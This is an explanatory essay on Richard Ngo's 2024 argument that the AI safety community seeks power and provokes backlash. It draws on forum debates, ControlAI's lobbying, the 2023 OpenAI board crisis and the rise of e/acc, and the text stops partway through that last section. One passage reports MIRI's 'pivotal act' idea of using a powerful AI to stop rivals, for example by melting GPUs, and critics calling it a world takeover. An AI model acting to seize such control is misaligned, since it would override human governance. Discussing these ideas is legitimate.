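# Richard Ngo's case for more cooperative AI safety strategies

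## What Ngo argued in 2024

Richard Ngo is an AI researcher and philosopher who works on the risks and governance of advanced AI. In July 2024 he published a short forum post criticising his own field's strategy. He argued that people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI tend to gather power, and that the rest of the world resists groups that do this. He expected this contest to get harder as AI became more important, and he urged his colleagues to rely less on control and more on other people's cooperation.

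Ngo studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and then machine learning at Cambridge, as he told the podcast Manifold. He worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a research engineer on early methods of training models from human feedback. He then spent a year on a philosophy doctorate before joining OpenAI in 2021 as an in-house futurist and governance researcher. He resigned in November 2024 to do mostly independent research. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* quoted his farewell message, in which he wrote that the events of the previous year had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. He was still an OpenAI employee when he wrote the post. He disclosed this in its first paragraph, adding that the post was personal and that OpenAI had not reviewed it.

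The AI safety community here means the researchers, advocates, funders and organisations mainly concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Whether they form one community is disputed. Many of them came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Ngo's later and more critical essay *What just happened?* says that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to that movement, became active in the field around the time OpenAI was founded. The community also had ties to the companies it worried about. An insider quoted in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* thought that the community's ideas and people had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and regretted it.

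Ngo's post, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, is abstract, partly because he thought the topic was sensitive. He does not single out any scandal, bill or campaign. He wanted to make people aware of certain dynamics more than to prescribe a response.

### Structural power-seeking

Ngo calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it "tends to take actions which significantly increase its power". The definition doesn't depend on motives, so a group can fit it even if its members are selfless and its actions wise. Ngo grants that doing the right thing for the right reasons often means accumulating some power.

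His six examples are ordinary activities, and most people who do them would probably describe them in other terms. The community tries to raise a lot of money, gain influence inside governments and corporations, and control how people shape the values of AI systems. It favours people who already worry about AI risk in hiring and grantmaking. It tries to withhold some information, such as research findings or model weights, the trained parameters that let anyone who has them run a model. It also recruits students, some of them still in high school.

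An organisation that works on AI risk has good reason to prefer staff who take the risk seriously, since they will understand the work and care about doing it. But if many organisations hire this way, and funders choose grantees this way too, a growing share of the money and the influential posts goes to people with one outlook, even if nobody intended that.

Ngo says that every group that wants to change something seeks power to some degree, because otherwise "you can't get anything done". But he thinks the AI safety community does so more than most other advocacy groups, and he attributes the difference to its habits of thought and its make-up.

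The community is unusually consequentialist, meaning that it judges actions by their results, and it cares a great deal about effectiveness. Someone who reasons backwards from a desired result will quickly conclude that power is useful. People who think first about duties or good character are more likely to find that step distasteful. The community also feels more urgency and responsibility than most. Many members believe that the rest of the world will act too late, and that somebody therefore needs a central plan. Finally, the community focuses on elites with similar motivations. Ngo attributes this partly to the community's youth, since the environmentalist movement has had far longer to broaden, partly to the abstractness of the risks, and partly to a founder effect, the lasting influence of whoever started the field.

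He presents these traits as descriptions and adds that urgency and consequentialism are often appropriate. He gives no figures, such as spending or posts held, for the comparison with other movements, so it rests on his own knowledge of the field. This is a real gap because his argument depends heavily on the comparison. If environmentalists and trade associations seek power just as much, then the resistance that AI safety meets is normal for advocacy, and the community has less reason to change its own approach.

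### Why outsiders resist

Ngo thinks that societies have strong "defense mechanisms" against groups that seem to be gaining power, and that these often operate whatever the group's stated motive. Outsiders cannot see motives, and a sincere group will often do the same things as a self-interested one, so he does not attribute the reaction to stupidity or malice.

A group's stated motive is weak evidence of its sincerity when sincere and self-serving groups would say much the same thing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks a group is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving. A sincere group will certainly say that it needs influence to protect the public, and a self-serving group will say so 90% of the time because it knows how good this sounds. Hearing the statement should then raise the outsider's confidence that the group is sincere from 50% to about 53%.

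The outsider can often see who would end up with more power. So people look at a policy's net effect on the balance of power, even when the arguments for it are good. Ngo calls this a useful strategy in a world where arguments are often after-the-fact justifications for seeking power. For example, a company may withhold a model's weights because it fears that strangers will remove the safeguards, or because it wants to keep its customers. Either way, the company keeps control of the model, so someone who distrusts it can object without first settling which reason is the real one.

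This way of judging leads people to resist even honest groups with sound policies, and Ngo thinks AI safety is in this position. Better arguments help less than the community would expect, because its opponents are partly responding to something other than the arguments.

He lists five kinds of backlash that had already appeared by mid-2024:

- strong public criticism of decisions not to release models;
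- strong public criticism of centralised funding, such as billionaire philanthropy;
- journalism campaigns that took a "conspiratorial" angle on AI safety;
- criticism from the AI ethics community, whose members concentrate more on present harms such as discrimination, about "whose values" AI systems would follow;
- the development of an accelerationist movement focused on open-source AI.

Ngo does not match these to his six examples of power-seeking, but several are easy to match. The complaint about billionaires corresponds to the fundraising, the question of whose values to the attempt to shape AI values, and the anger over unreleased models to the withholding of weights. These matches make his account plausible, but they do not show that the power-seeking caused the reactions. Effective accelerationists (e/acc), who want faster technological progress and oppose most limits on AI, are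 the hardest case because people disagree about what gave rise to their movement.

Ngo writes that it is easy to overrate the effect of bad publicity, and that attempts to avoid it often do more harm than the publicity would have done. He is more concerned about reputational damage that accumulates over the years and feeds an "us vs them" mentality, which makes it harder for people to find out what is true. He saw this most clearly in the debate over open-source AI. On this account, the backlash damages the community's thinking as well as its standing, because members who feel under attack become worse at noticing when their critics are right.

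He also concedes that most big companies, not just AI safety groups, are strongly power-seeking in his sense. He thinks this is a big reason why the public is so sceptical of them. This applies especially to companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He wrote about the safety community instead because everybody already expects companies to seek power, so the point is "priced in", and because he thought his ideas would remain useful to people who had to deal with power-seeking companies. His later criticism of the AI companies went much further.

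### Why the gamble gets larger

Ngo's third claim is that resistance will not be constant, so the community cannot plan for a fixed amount of it. He says the "variance" of power-seeking strategies, meaning how widely their outcomes spread around the average, will keep increasing.

Ngo argued that people who took AGI seriously in 2024 could invest money, time or social standing early, which might bring them far more power later if AI became much more important. The drawback was that other people would notice the same opportunity. Ngo thought there had been relatively few struggles over who controls AI because few people yet believed that such control was an important kind of power. Once they did, the struggles would grow and attract "people who are extremely good at winning them". He saw an early sign of this change in safety advocates' role in founding three leading AGI companies.

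Greater variance does not by itself make a strategy worse. Someone who expects disaster by default might prefer a wild gamble to a predictable course that leads to the same disaster. Ngo's practical conclusion also depends on his claim, at the end of the passage, that the arrival of skilled contenders makes strategies that require power harder to carry out. If so, the average prospects of these strategies fall as well as becoming more variable. This seems right for a community made up largely of researchers, who have no special talent for political combat. It is less clear how far an early start would make up for the lack of talent, and Ngo does not estimate it.

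### Legitimacy and competence

Ngo offers two ways to reduce the problem, and in an edit he added a third that he thought might matter most in practice.

One of Ngo's proposals is to put more effort into legitimacy, which here means that outsiders accept that a group acts openly and within fair limits. His two examples are informing the public and creating mechanisms that stop power from becoming too concentrated even when AGI arrives. This follows from his account of the defence mechanisms, because if people judge a group by its effect on the balance of power, they have much less reason to resist work that spreads knowledge or limits everyone's power, including the group's own. Ngo says only that such work is much less likely to look like power-seeking. A public information campaign can still look like propaganda to someone who distrusts its funders.

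Ngo's other proposal is to care more about competence. The AI safety community had tended to ask whether ministers, officials and executives were worried about AI risk, but Ngo thinks this is becoming less important. Nearly all humans are incumbents whom AGI might displace, so their interests largely coincide. Many people were making predictable mistakes in 2024 because they did not yet take AGI very seriously, and he expected this to pass as its capabilities and risks became less speculative. People will still differ in how well they cope with confusing and stressful situations, which he expected to become more common. On this view, it makes sense to support a capable official who is not currently worried about AI risk over a worried one who handles a crisis badly.

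In the comments, Lukas Gloor agreed with much of this but pointed out that the two qualities are related. He argued that by 2024, failing to take AI risk seriously was fairly strong evidence that someone lacked important forms of competence. He thought this inference was stronger for machine-learning scientists and people at AI laboratories, who see the technology up close, than for policy staff in Washington.

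Ngo accepted the point but replied that people who take AI risk seriously typically lack other important forms of competence, which he did not think was a coincidence. Taking very abstract ideas seriously requires a "thinking-first" attitude, while doing well in complex, fast-moving environments requires an "action-first" one. A person can cultivate both, but most people who have either lean towards one. So a community that selects people for having worried early about an abstract danger will probably end up short of people who act well under pressure. Neither Gloor nor Ngo offers data. Still, Ngo's reply gives the advice on competence a practical basis beyond tolerance, since it identifies something the community lacks and is unlikely to acquire through its usual hiring.

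### Giving up the duty to "ensure"

In the edit, Ngo added advice about mindset. People in AI safety often say that they must "ensure" that things go well, or that a plan must be "sufficient" for that. He thinks this language biases them towards trying to control other people.

If someone believes their job is to guarantee a good outcome, anyone else who is free to act unreasonably threatens the plan. A company might ignore the safety standard, a legislator might vote the wrong way, or a researcher might publish a dangerous result. To remove these risks, the planner has to restrict what those people can do. A planner who wanted only to improve the odds could leave many of these risks in place and still consider the work a success.

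Ngo feared that the planner would get caught in a loop. The people whose choices the planner tries to restrict notice and push back, for the reasons he had already given. The plan then looks shakier, so the planner worries more and seeks more control, which brings more resistance. The loop is hard to leave because each failure looks to the planner like proof of too little control, when the attempt at control caused the failure. Ngo suspected that the talk of ensuring things came mostly from "a kind of internal alarm bell", with little careful weighing of pros and cons, and he expected that sort of motivation to backfire in general.

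Ngo writes that nobody should be in this frame of mind unless they are literally the President of the United States, "and maybe not even then". He proposes the more modest job of making contributions such that things are more likely to go well if the wider world cooperates. The main change is accepting that other people may not cooperate and that the plan may then fail.

Ngo could recommend this calmly because he expected that, as AI capabilities "steadily grow", more and more people would become worried enough to join the coalition, provided the community had not alienated them first. His argument depends heavily on that growth being steady. If dangerous systems arrive before the public becomes concerned, a coalition that waits for recruits will form too late. Many in the community believe this will happen, by Ngo's own account of their sense of urgency. The disagreement about strategy therefore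 rests on a factual disagreement about whether the rest of the world will become worried in time.

### A proposal that leaves a fifth of the problem alone

The edit grew out of an exchange in the comments. A reader doubted that anyone could have avoided organised opposition, since someone would eventually propose a policy that accelerationists disliked, and asked what Ngo would have people do instead. He answered that, by default, people should design a proposal to be useless in, say, 20% of the scenarios they fear, or to leave 20% of the work undone, because trying to cover the last 20% creates "really disproportionate pushback". Trusting other people to do the remaining work looks less like a bid for power, and he thought it more robust than centralising everything under one plan.

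His example was open weights, which the debate of 2024 usually called open source. He advised people whose typical disaster scenario involves AGI that a big company or a government builds or deploys to basically ignore open source. He admitted that it could matter in unlikely scenarios, such as if a group of hackers beat the big companies to AGI, or if the big companies responsibly stopped while open-source developers carried on. But he said that designing proposals around those cases was like "trying to put out candles when your house is on fire".

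An example shows when the trade is worth making, again with invented numbers apart from Ngo's 20%. Suppose 80% of the danger comes from large developers and 20% from open weights, and a law removes whatever danger it covers. A narrow law that covers only the large developers has a 50% chance of passing, so on average it removes 40% of the danger. A broad law that covers everything would need at least a 40% chance of passing to do as well. If the fight over open weights cuts its chances to 25%, the broad law removes only 25% of the danger on average, and the narrow one is clearly better. If the fight lowers its chances by only a few points, the broad law is better. The choice depends on whether covering the last fifth really does provoke disproportionate opposition, which is an empirical question about politics.

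Ngo also expected wide support for regulating AI laboratories within a few years, from governments, wider society and even the laboratories themselves, unless the proposals became "toxic" in the meantime. Turning them into a referendum on open source was one of the best ways he could imagine to make them toxic. In that case, the defeat of a broad law would also hurt the chances of later, narrower ones.

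The rule gives different people different answers because each person is meant to drop the least likely 20% of their own list. Some people's typical scenario is closer to the one that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks described in a paper on natural selection among AIs, in which competition itself favours systems that pursue their own interests. Ngo accepted that it made sense for these people to keep opposing open source, though he thought they were wrong about the danger.

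Another commenter objected to the picture of hackers, noting that the largest supplier of open weights at the time was Meta, whose newest Llama model rivalled the best models available. The example is therefore less simple than Ngo's comparison with candles suggests. A rule that applied only to the largest developers would cover Meta and could still leave small open-source projects alone. But its drafters would have to decide whether a large developer that complies may publish its weights, and either way they would be taking a side in the dispute that Ngo wanted them to stay out of.

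## Objections to the argument, and Ngo's answers

Readers argued with Ngo at length in the comments, and he replied to many of them. Some doubted that his central term referred to anything real. Others thought his advice was too risky for a field trying to prevent a catastrophe, or objected that it came from an OpenAI employee.

### Alice at the networking event

Akash, a commenter, agreed with much of the post but thought "power-seeking" was a loaded term. If Alice said she was going to a networking event because she might meet someone who could help her get a job in housing policy, and Bob called this a power-seeking move, most people would find his remark bizarre. Yet Alice does hope to gain influence within government, which is one of Ngo's examples of power-seeking. Akash thought the real question was whether she was going about it in the right way.

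Ngo disagreed. He thought people should assume by default that accumulating power provokes resistance, and that the hope of avoiding this by being cleverer is "mostly an illusion". He compared this hope to a mistake people make with causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose each act for the effects it causes. His point seems to be that someone can make each move tactfully and still forget that other people respond to the general policy behind the moves.

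Akash then suspected Ngo of retreating from the bold claim that seeking any influence is bad because it triggers resistance to a milder one, that some ways of seeking power have social costs that people underrate. Akash accepted the milder claim. Ngo said he held neither. He had written several times that power-seeking was not bad overall and only had the one bad effect of triggering resistance, and he was talking about gaining power by any method. One networking event doesn't make Alice a power-seeker, just as one grain of sand doesn't make a heap, but she would obviously be one if she took every opportunity to pitch herself to the most powerful people she could find. Ngo was describing that kind of pattern, which he thought the AI safety community showed more than other groups.

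Ngo conceded that a skilled individual can often gain power without alarming anyone. He argued that this is much harder for a movement, because it needs to recruit politically savvy people, who undermine its original truth-seeking and altruistic culture. His remedies are therefore ways of achieving goals with less power. People who support competent officials try less hard to get their own person into the job, and people who care about legitimacy accept that their ideas will be harder to implement when others disagree.

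This answers the charge of retreating, but it isn't much help to someone with a decision to make. A funder can't tell from the heap comparison whether another fellowship programme in Washington would be one too many. Ngo's answer also commits him to the strong claim that outsiders care more about how much power a group gains than about how it behaves while gaining it.

### Compared with whom?

One commenter doubted this claim, citing the Gates Foundation as a counterexample. The foundation is very rich and seeks money from other billionaires for its causes. It influences the development of technology, works with dozens of governments and sometimes lobbies them. Ordinary think tanks also exist to influence governments, and nobody is very shocked by this. The commenter concluded that the world resists only some kinds of power-seeking.

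The foundation has faced some suspicion, including conspiracy theories about its work on vaccines, so it fits Ngo's account to some extent. But governments kept working with it. Ngo wants people to give up influence in order to avoid resistance, so it matters a lot for his advice that resistance can be real and still do little enough harm to live with.

Another critic thought the comparison between AI safety and other advocacy groups rested on "vibes". The critic asked whether Ngo was sure that the Sierra Club, the Club of Rome, the Mont Pelerin Society, the Fabian Society and the Anti-Defamation League sought less power than AI safety groups. Reorganising all of society around ecological sustainability, the critic argued, is surely a bigger ambition than making sure AI companies have managers who understand the alignment problem.

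Ngo replied that he had written "most other advocacy groups", not "any", and that he was not sure of the claim. He thought the critic was demanding a standard of proof that nobody applies to similar claims. Movements are hard to compare because they differ in so many ways, so he had named three features that set AI safety apart: its consequentialism, its urgency and its focus on like-minded elites. He added rapid growth as a fourth, and asked which features of the critic's examples made them more power-seeking than AI safety.

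It was reasonable for Ngo to fall back on features, but the examples are a bigger problem for his argument than he acknowledged. The Fabians were British socialists who tried to spread their ideas among people in power, and the Mont Pelerin Society did something similar for free-market economics. Both relied on small, educated and like-minded networks, and both had a large influence on government over several decades. They suggest that a movement can benefit from the elite focus Ngo describes, at least if it has decades to work. A third commenter asked for a more rigorous comparison with the climate movement, which would help more than exchanging examples.

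Such a comparison would have to include the close ties between AI safety advocates and AI companies, which are missing from Ngo's list. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* describes an imaginary world where Exxon and Greenpeace belong to one "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties, and where Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. The essay compares this with AI safety, where two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Environmentalists who ask for limits on oil companies don't usually have friends who run them. Given these ties, an outsider can reasonably wonder whether AI safety advocates are on the industry's side when they ask for limits on who may build AI.

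### One community or several

Some readers denied that there was a single community to criticise. One pointed out that people interested in AI safety include academics as different as Yoshua Bengio, Erik Brynjolfsson and Dawn Song, and suggested blaming the "Bay Area AI alignment community" instead. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thought even that label was too broad. He wanted to separate Lightcone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, from Open Philanthropy and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley.

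Habryka could point to the fact that Open Philanthropy was unable to fund Lightcone. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied Open Philanthropy's money, had ruled out grants to organisations that build the "rationalist" community around LessWrong. According to one commenter, the donor Dustin Moskovitz did not believe in this work and felt that funding it hurt his reputation. Habryka had spent about 40% of the previous year and a half trying to reform effective altruism. He had since taken steps, within what he considered reasonable bounds, to get that community "to shut down or disappear". He said he had built his own institutions to inform people, and had avoided plans in which he and his friends would gain power and then solve the problem.

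Ngo answered with a comparison to churches. Episcopalians and Baptists visit each other's churches, have similar motives and often campaign for the same policies. If an Episcopalian told a Muslim neighbour that the two groups share no power base because they argue about theology and one major funder supports only one of them, the neighbour would not be impressed. People also find it useful to talk about the US government as a power base although its parties fight bitterly, and about "big tech" although the companies compete fiercely.

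Ngo proposed judging the matter by how hard the factions fight and how many policies they share. He thought Habryka was exaggerating the fighting. AI ethics people, AI safety people and accelerationists attacked each other in major newspapers and used legal measures, which was far harsher than anything he had heard of inside AI safety. The safety groups tended to work together to support legislation, raise awareness of the risks and fund research into how models work internally. Ngo agreed that Lightcone was one of the least power-seeking organisations in the movement, but he would not say the same of MIRI, which by 2024 was campaigning for policies he thought would strongly centralise power.

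A commenter who knew more about churches then qualified the analogy. Conservative Anglicans and Baptists disagree about the point of worship, get their money from separate memberships and govern themselves very differently. But they campaign for many of the same laws and read some of the same media, so they are distinct power bases within a larger bloc. This seems to describe AI safety too.

It is enough for Ngo's argument that outsiders see the groups as a bloc. They probably do, since a senator or journalist has little reason to learn which foundation refuses to fund which forum. But if they do, his advice has a problem, because a restrained organisation gets little credit for its restraint and is still blamed for what the others do. The groups would have to restrain one another. Habryka had tried this, and he described the attempt as tiring and painful.

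### MIRI and the pivotal act

Commenters also discussed MIRI's older plans, which involved a "pivotal act", meaning the use of a powerful but controllable AI to prevent anyone else from building a more dangerous one. The usual example was melting all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, used it to illustrate the scale required and said it would not actually work.

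Some commenters thought MIRI's plan amounted to taking over the world, and others found that description grossly inaccurate. The plan's defenders said that MIRI wanted the smallest act that would end the danger and did not want to replace governments. In the long run, they said, MIRI hoped for an AI guided by what humanity would want if people were better informed and had more time to think, which would limit the influence of whoever built it. One critic replied that any private plan of this kind would have to start as terrorism, and might turn into insurrection once a government tried to seize the AI. Another commenter thought it mattered who would carry out the act, because asking the US government to do it would hardly make the people asking more powerful.

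Ngo thought the whole debate missed his point. He argued that MIRI was trying to accumulate a lot of power, and that outsiders would resist this whether or not MIRI's promise to use it well was sincere. He added that MIRI's kind of power had been too strange to provoke most of the usual resistance, although some people called the group a cult.

But his answer does not refute the point about who would act. If people judge proposals by their effect on the balance of power, they should be able to distinguish a group that wants to control AI from one that wants an elected government to control it. Ngo thinks most proposals for AI safety regulation would, openly or not, let AI safety people decide which models are allowed. Whether they would depends on who writes the rules and staffs the regulator, which a bill can specify. Its drafters can therefore reduce suspicion without relying on anyone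 to trust their motives.

### If only power would be enough

Another critic agreed that legitimacy and competence were good but expected neither to help much. This critic thought the world would need people with a rare combination of qualities in positions of power to get through the arrival of advanced AI. Broadly competent officials would not be enough, and a larger and more respected community might not be either, since in the critic's view only a narrow part of it was right about the problem. The critic wanted any such power to come with constraints on its later use, and found unconstrained power suspicious and "icky".

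The argument is hard to dismiss if you accept its premises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ngo's approach gives the world a 1% chance of avoiding disaster and a bid for power gives it 5%. The bid is then the better choice, even if it angers everyone. Ngo's advice makes sense only if cooperation has a decent chance of working.

Ngo replied that a mistaken estimate of how likely disaster was had pushed the critic, like Yudkowsky, into this position. People in that position feel they are seeking only as much power as the situation requires, but Ngo saw a bias, because people find it especially easy to conclude that they should have more power. He thought most people around LessWrong were fairly well defended against naive power grabs, and worried mainly that the belief would draw effort away from other strategies.

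The critic denied working backwards from a probability of doom, saying that both the probability and the strategy came from a model of why AI is dangerous. They added that their own biases were against seeking power. The critic also thought that Ngo relied too much on comparisons with past cases, because someone still has to judge whether those cases resemble this one, and suitable cases may not exist.

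Neither Ngo nor the critic can settle the disagreement by explaining what led the other to their view. Ngo's point about bias is a good reason to recheck the reasoning, since many people in history have decided that only they could be trusted with power and few were right, but it doesn't show that this reasoning is wrong. The critic's case is also incomplete, because the critic admitted that it was not obvious whether any good strategy combines enough power to stop dangerous AI with reliable limits on that power. Such a strategy would look a lot like the mechanisms against concentrated power that Ngo recommends.

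Will Aldred, commenting on *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, suggested that the community could get better at winning power struggles. He admitted that this would be uncooperative but thought it worth pursuing to some degree. Ngo's remarks about movements apply here, since people who are good at such struggles would change the culture of whatever they joined. Still, Ngo's own approach also needs political skill, because someone has to work out which parts of a proposal will provoke a fight and then persuade allies to drop them. Another commenter observed that AI safety people were "mostly not even practitioners" of public relations, let alone masters, and thought they should learn how people change their minds before provoking more resistance.

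### An employee of OpenAI gives advice

Ngo's original post didn't disclose that he worked for OpenAI. He added the disclosure after readers complained. One reader found the omission glaring because OpenAI was trying to build what it called the most powerful technology humanity had invented, and so was seeking far more power than the people Ngo was criticising. The reader also thought the company would probably benefit if the AI safety community had little influence, and saw a fine line between being cooperative and only supporting policies that big companies were comfortable with.

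The reader suspected that Ngo might still be working at OpenAI partly because his sincere beliefs suited it, though nobody in this exchange accused him of writing propaganda. The reader compared him to a tobacco company employee who advises anti-smoking campaigners. The advice might be useful, but the campaigners should know where it came from. On another occasion, Ngo was discussing campaigns to pause AI in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* when someone asked him to mention his conflict of interest, and he agreed to add it. The person who asked remembered becoming much more positive about advertising after starting work at Google, and slowly more cynical again after leaving.

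Ngo did not accept selection as a reason for disclaimers. He argued that people who had only ever worked at nonprofits would then have to disclose that too, and there would be no clear place to stop. He agreed that employees may filter out ideas that could get them into trouble, perhaps without noticing, and thought this was worth a disclaimer. He also added the passage on the companies' own power-seeking.

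Ngo's answer only partly satisfied the reader, who objected that people may expect companies in general to seek power without realising how unusual this company's ambitions were. The reader added that much of what Ngo called power-seeking consisted of people trying to stop him and his colleagues.

That last point is the substantial one, and disclosure doesn't answer it. If the safety community gives up influence and the companies don't, power shifts towards the companies, which is the sort of concentration Ngo says he wants to prevent. His best defence is that he also recommended mechanisms against concentrated power, which would bind OpenAI as much as anyone, but he never explained how a community with less influence would get them adopted over the companies' opposition. The conflict of interest also gives readers a reason to be careful about claims that rest on his personal knowledge, such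 as the comparison with other movements, though they can check his reasoning about incentives themselves.

### Shaming the people who build AI

Some people think the field has been far too polite. In a 2025 forum debate, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that anyone who believes AI companies are endangering every child on Earth should say that the people who work there are doing evil, and should stigmatise and ostracise them. This was partly a matter of credibility, because parents denounce whoever threatens their children, so ordinary people who see no outrage will conclude that the threat isn't real. Miller also thought the polite approach had already been tried and hadn't worked. Safety experts had talked to AI developers for a decade, and well-meaning people had joined the companies to nudge them in safer directions, while capabilities pulled further ahead of safety and salaries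 rose. He wanted to let ostracised workers redeem themselves later by blowing the whistle on their employers.

Even people who shared his view of the companies disagreed about how to treat individuals. One cited a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for some local hooligans to die, and his wife tells him to pray for an end to sins instead of sinners. On this view, it is right to call the work evil, but calling a person evil prevents the gradual change of mind that campaigners need. A researcher who worked on alignment at OpenAI, and so was one of the intended targets, said the tactic would not work on people like him. He found the thread's comparisons with Nazis abhorrent and thought radicals often delay the causes they support.

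Ngo's argument gives a further reason for caution, because public shaming is a direct attempt to control other people's choices and encourages the "us vs them" thinking he warned about. People who stir up anger may also lose control of it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack that AI safety insiders condemned and parts of the anti-AI public celebrated. It suggests the violence may have been foreseeable, because the community sounded the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's fear and anger into political action.

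But Miller is right that a movement can be too accommodating to be believed. If its members say that a company may kill everyone and then go to work there, the public has reason to doubt their sincerity. Stigmatising the work while remaining welcoming to the people who do it addresses much of this problem with fewer drawbacks.

### ControlAI and the lawmakers

A campaign in Britain tried openness without the shaming. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) described how the nonprofit ControlAI contacted politicians, mostly by cold email, and told them plainly that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Alfour designed the campaign. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, which interviewed him, he advises ControlAI and co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture.

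Policy experts had warned him that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or binding regulation, and had suggested he raise "current issues" instead. He disagreed, because he thought the hard part was getting lawmakers' attention and informing them, since most had never heard of these risks, and that persuading them was the easiest step. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* gives an early count of 60 meetings and 20 signatures. By February 2026, Alfour reported, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in just over a year, and 112 had backed its campaign. The campaign also led to two House of Lords debates in January, one on extinction risk from AI and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

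A critic replying to Alfour pointed out that only 35 of the 112 signatories sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The rest came from the Lords and the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic looked up five of the MPs at random and found that one had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks on matters such as deepfakes and data centres. A parliamentary motion about the dangers of chatbots had attracted 33 MPs the same month, so 35 MPs signing a critical statement about AI was perhaps not very remarkable. Alfour answered that he was only trying to show that the experts had been wrong about what politicians were willing to hear.

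He has good evidence for that narrower point. More than a hundred politicians signed the statement, in which they mentioned extinction, said that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asked the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. But such support does not guarantee a law. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum essay, reports that 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real powers, yet the government's AI bill has stalled.

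Ngo is not necessarily committed to opposing this campaign, even though lobbying lawmakers is an attempt to gain influence within government. He gave informing the public as an example of legitimate work, and ControlAI told elected politicians what it actually feared and left the decision to them. That is much closer to his advice than quietly placing sympathetic staff in ministries would be. It is also more honest than campaigning on a lesser issue for an undisclosed reason. Habryka accused ControlAI of doing this in an earlier campaign against deepfakes, which he found misleading and suspected was really meant to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and said that deepfakes made it much easier to commit fraud and produce non-consensual sexual images.

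The policy conflicts with Ngo's argument more than the method does. A moratorium on superintelligence would give somebody a great deal of control over AI, and it aims to cover nearly every dangerous case, whereas Ngo would leave some uncovered. Ngo has written that public advocacy for strong governance can be valuable, but that calls to pause AI risk making things worse. He urged campaigners to look for ways to keep the benefits while reducing that risk. One commenter on his original post joked that somebody would soon discover society's defence mechanisms against legitimacy too, starting with public criticism of people who try to persuade the public.

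Ngo's prediction about resistance applies to bills that would take money or control away from someone. A statement of concern takes almost nothing from AI companies and gives them little reason to fight, so we can't determine from ControlAI's signatures whether he is right.

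## Did seeking influence cause the backlash?

The fights over AI in the United States since late 2023 are a better test, because the people involved stood to lose money or control. Ngo brought up only two of them, the debate over open-source AI in his post and, in the comments, SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models.

### Three explanations

Ngo thinks people resist groups that seem to be gaining power, whatever the groups want it for. If he is right, we would expect critics to complain about who would be in control, and some of those critics to have nothing to lose from the proposals. We would also expect the AI industry to meet similar resistance when it seeks influence.

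A simpler explanation is that people oppose rules that would hurt their interests. Polluters fought environmental rules because the rules were expensive, and would have done so however modest the environmentalists had been. If this is right, we would expect the opponents of AI safety to be mostly people who would lose money or freedom, to organise when a rule that would hurt them looks likely to pass, and to talk about power mainly as a tactic.

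A LessWrong reviewer gave *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* a score of 0 because they had a different explanation for the backlash. The reviewer accepted Ngo's facts but thought he had underestimated how hard it is to keep a prominent issue out of party politics. Americans have sorted themselves socially into two camps, so by default any issue that becomes prominent enough will divide them, unless the country adopts something like proportional voting. Safety advocates need to make AI prominent to get laws passed, so on this view the issue will become polarised however tactful they are. If the reviewer is right, Republicans and Democrats should move apart on AI as they hear more about it.

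These explanations can all be partly true, so the useful evidence is whatever fits one of them much better than the others.

### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days.

Two of the four directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Many people in Silicon Valley, including the investor Vinod Khosla, blamed the movement. The directors gave a different reason. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and misled it, including about the company's safety processes. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement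 about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

The blame fits Ngo's account quite well, since outsiders largely ignored the stated motive and asked which group would end up in control. But the staff had a financial reason to revolt, and party politics had little to do with it. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk.

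The directors also weren't gaining power, because they already had the legal right to dismiss Altman. They failed because almost nobody whose cooperation they needed accepted their decision, and they had explained it in a few vague sentences. Their failure is better evidence for Ngo's advice about legitimacy than for his claim that gaining power provokes resistance.

### How e/acc became a political force

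Effective accelerationism began in 2022, mostly among anonymous accounts on Twitter. In the comments on his post, Ngo distinguished those early accounts from the organised political force the movement became. He called the result "a massive own goal", claiming that hostility to open source within the AI safety community had played a significant role in the change and was perhaps its biggest single cause. He reasoned that a movement forms more easily when it has an enemy.

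Ngo offered two pieces of evidence. He had seen e/acc flags that adapted a libertarian slogan to dare the authorities to "come and take" people's GPUs, and he thought AI governance proposals had directly prompted them. He had also talked to several principled libertarians who he thought were too mature for online memes but had moved towards e/acc because they shared its opposition to SB 1047.

Akash, the commenter who had objected to the term "power-seeking", thought accelerationists and safety advocates would have clashed even if nobody in AI safety had mentioned open source. Accelerationists support open source as a means to faster progress, while safety advocates generally don't think maximum speed is good for the world, so they would have fought over the first serious proposal to slow anything down.

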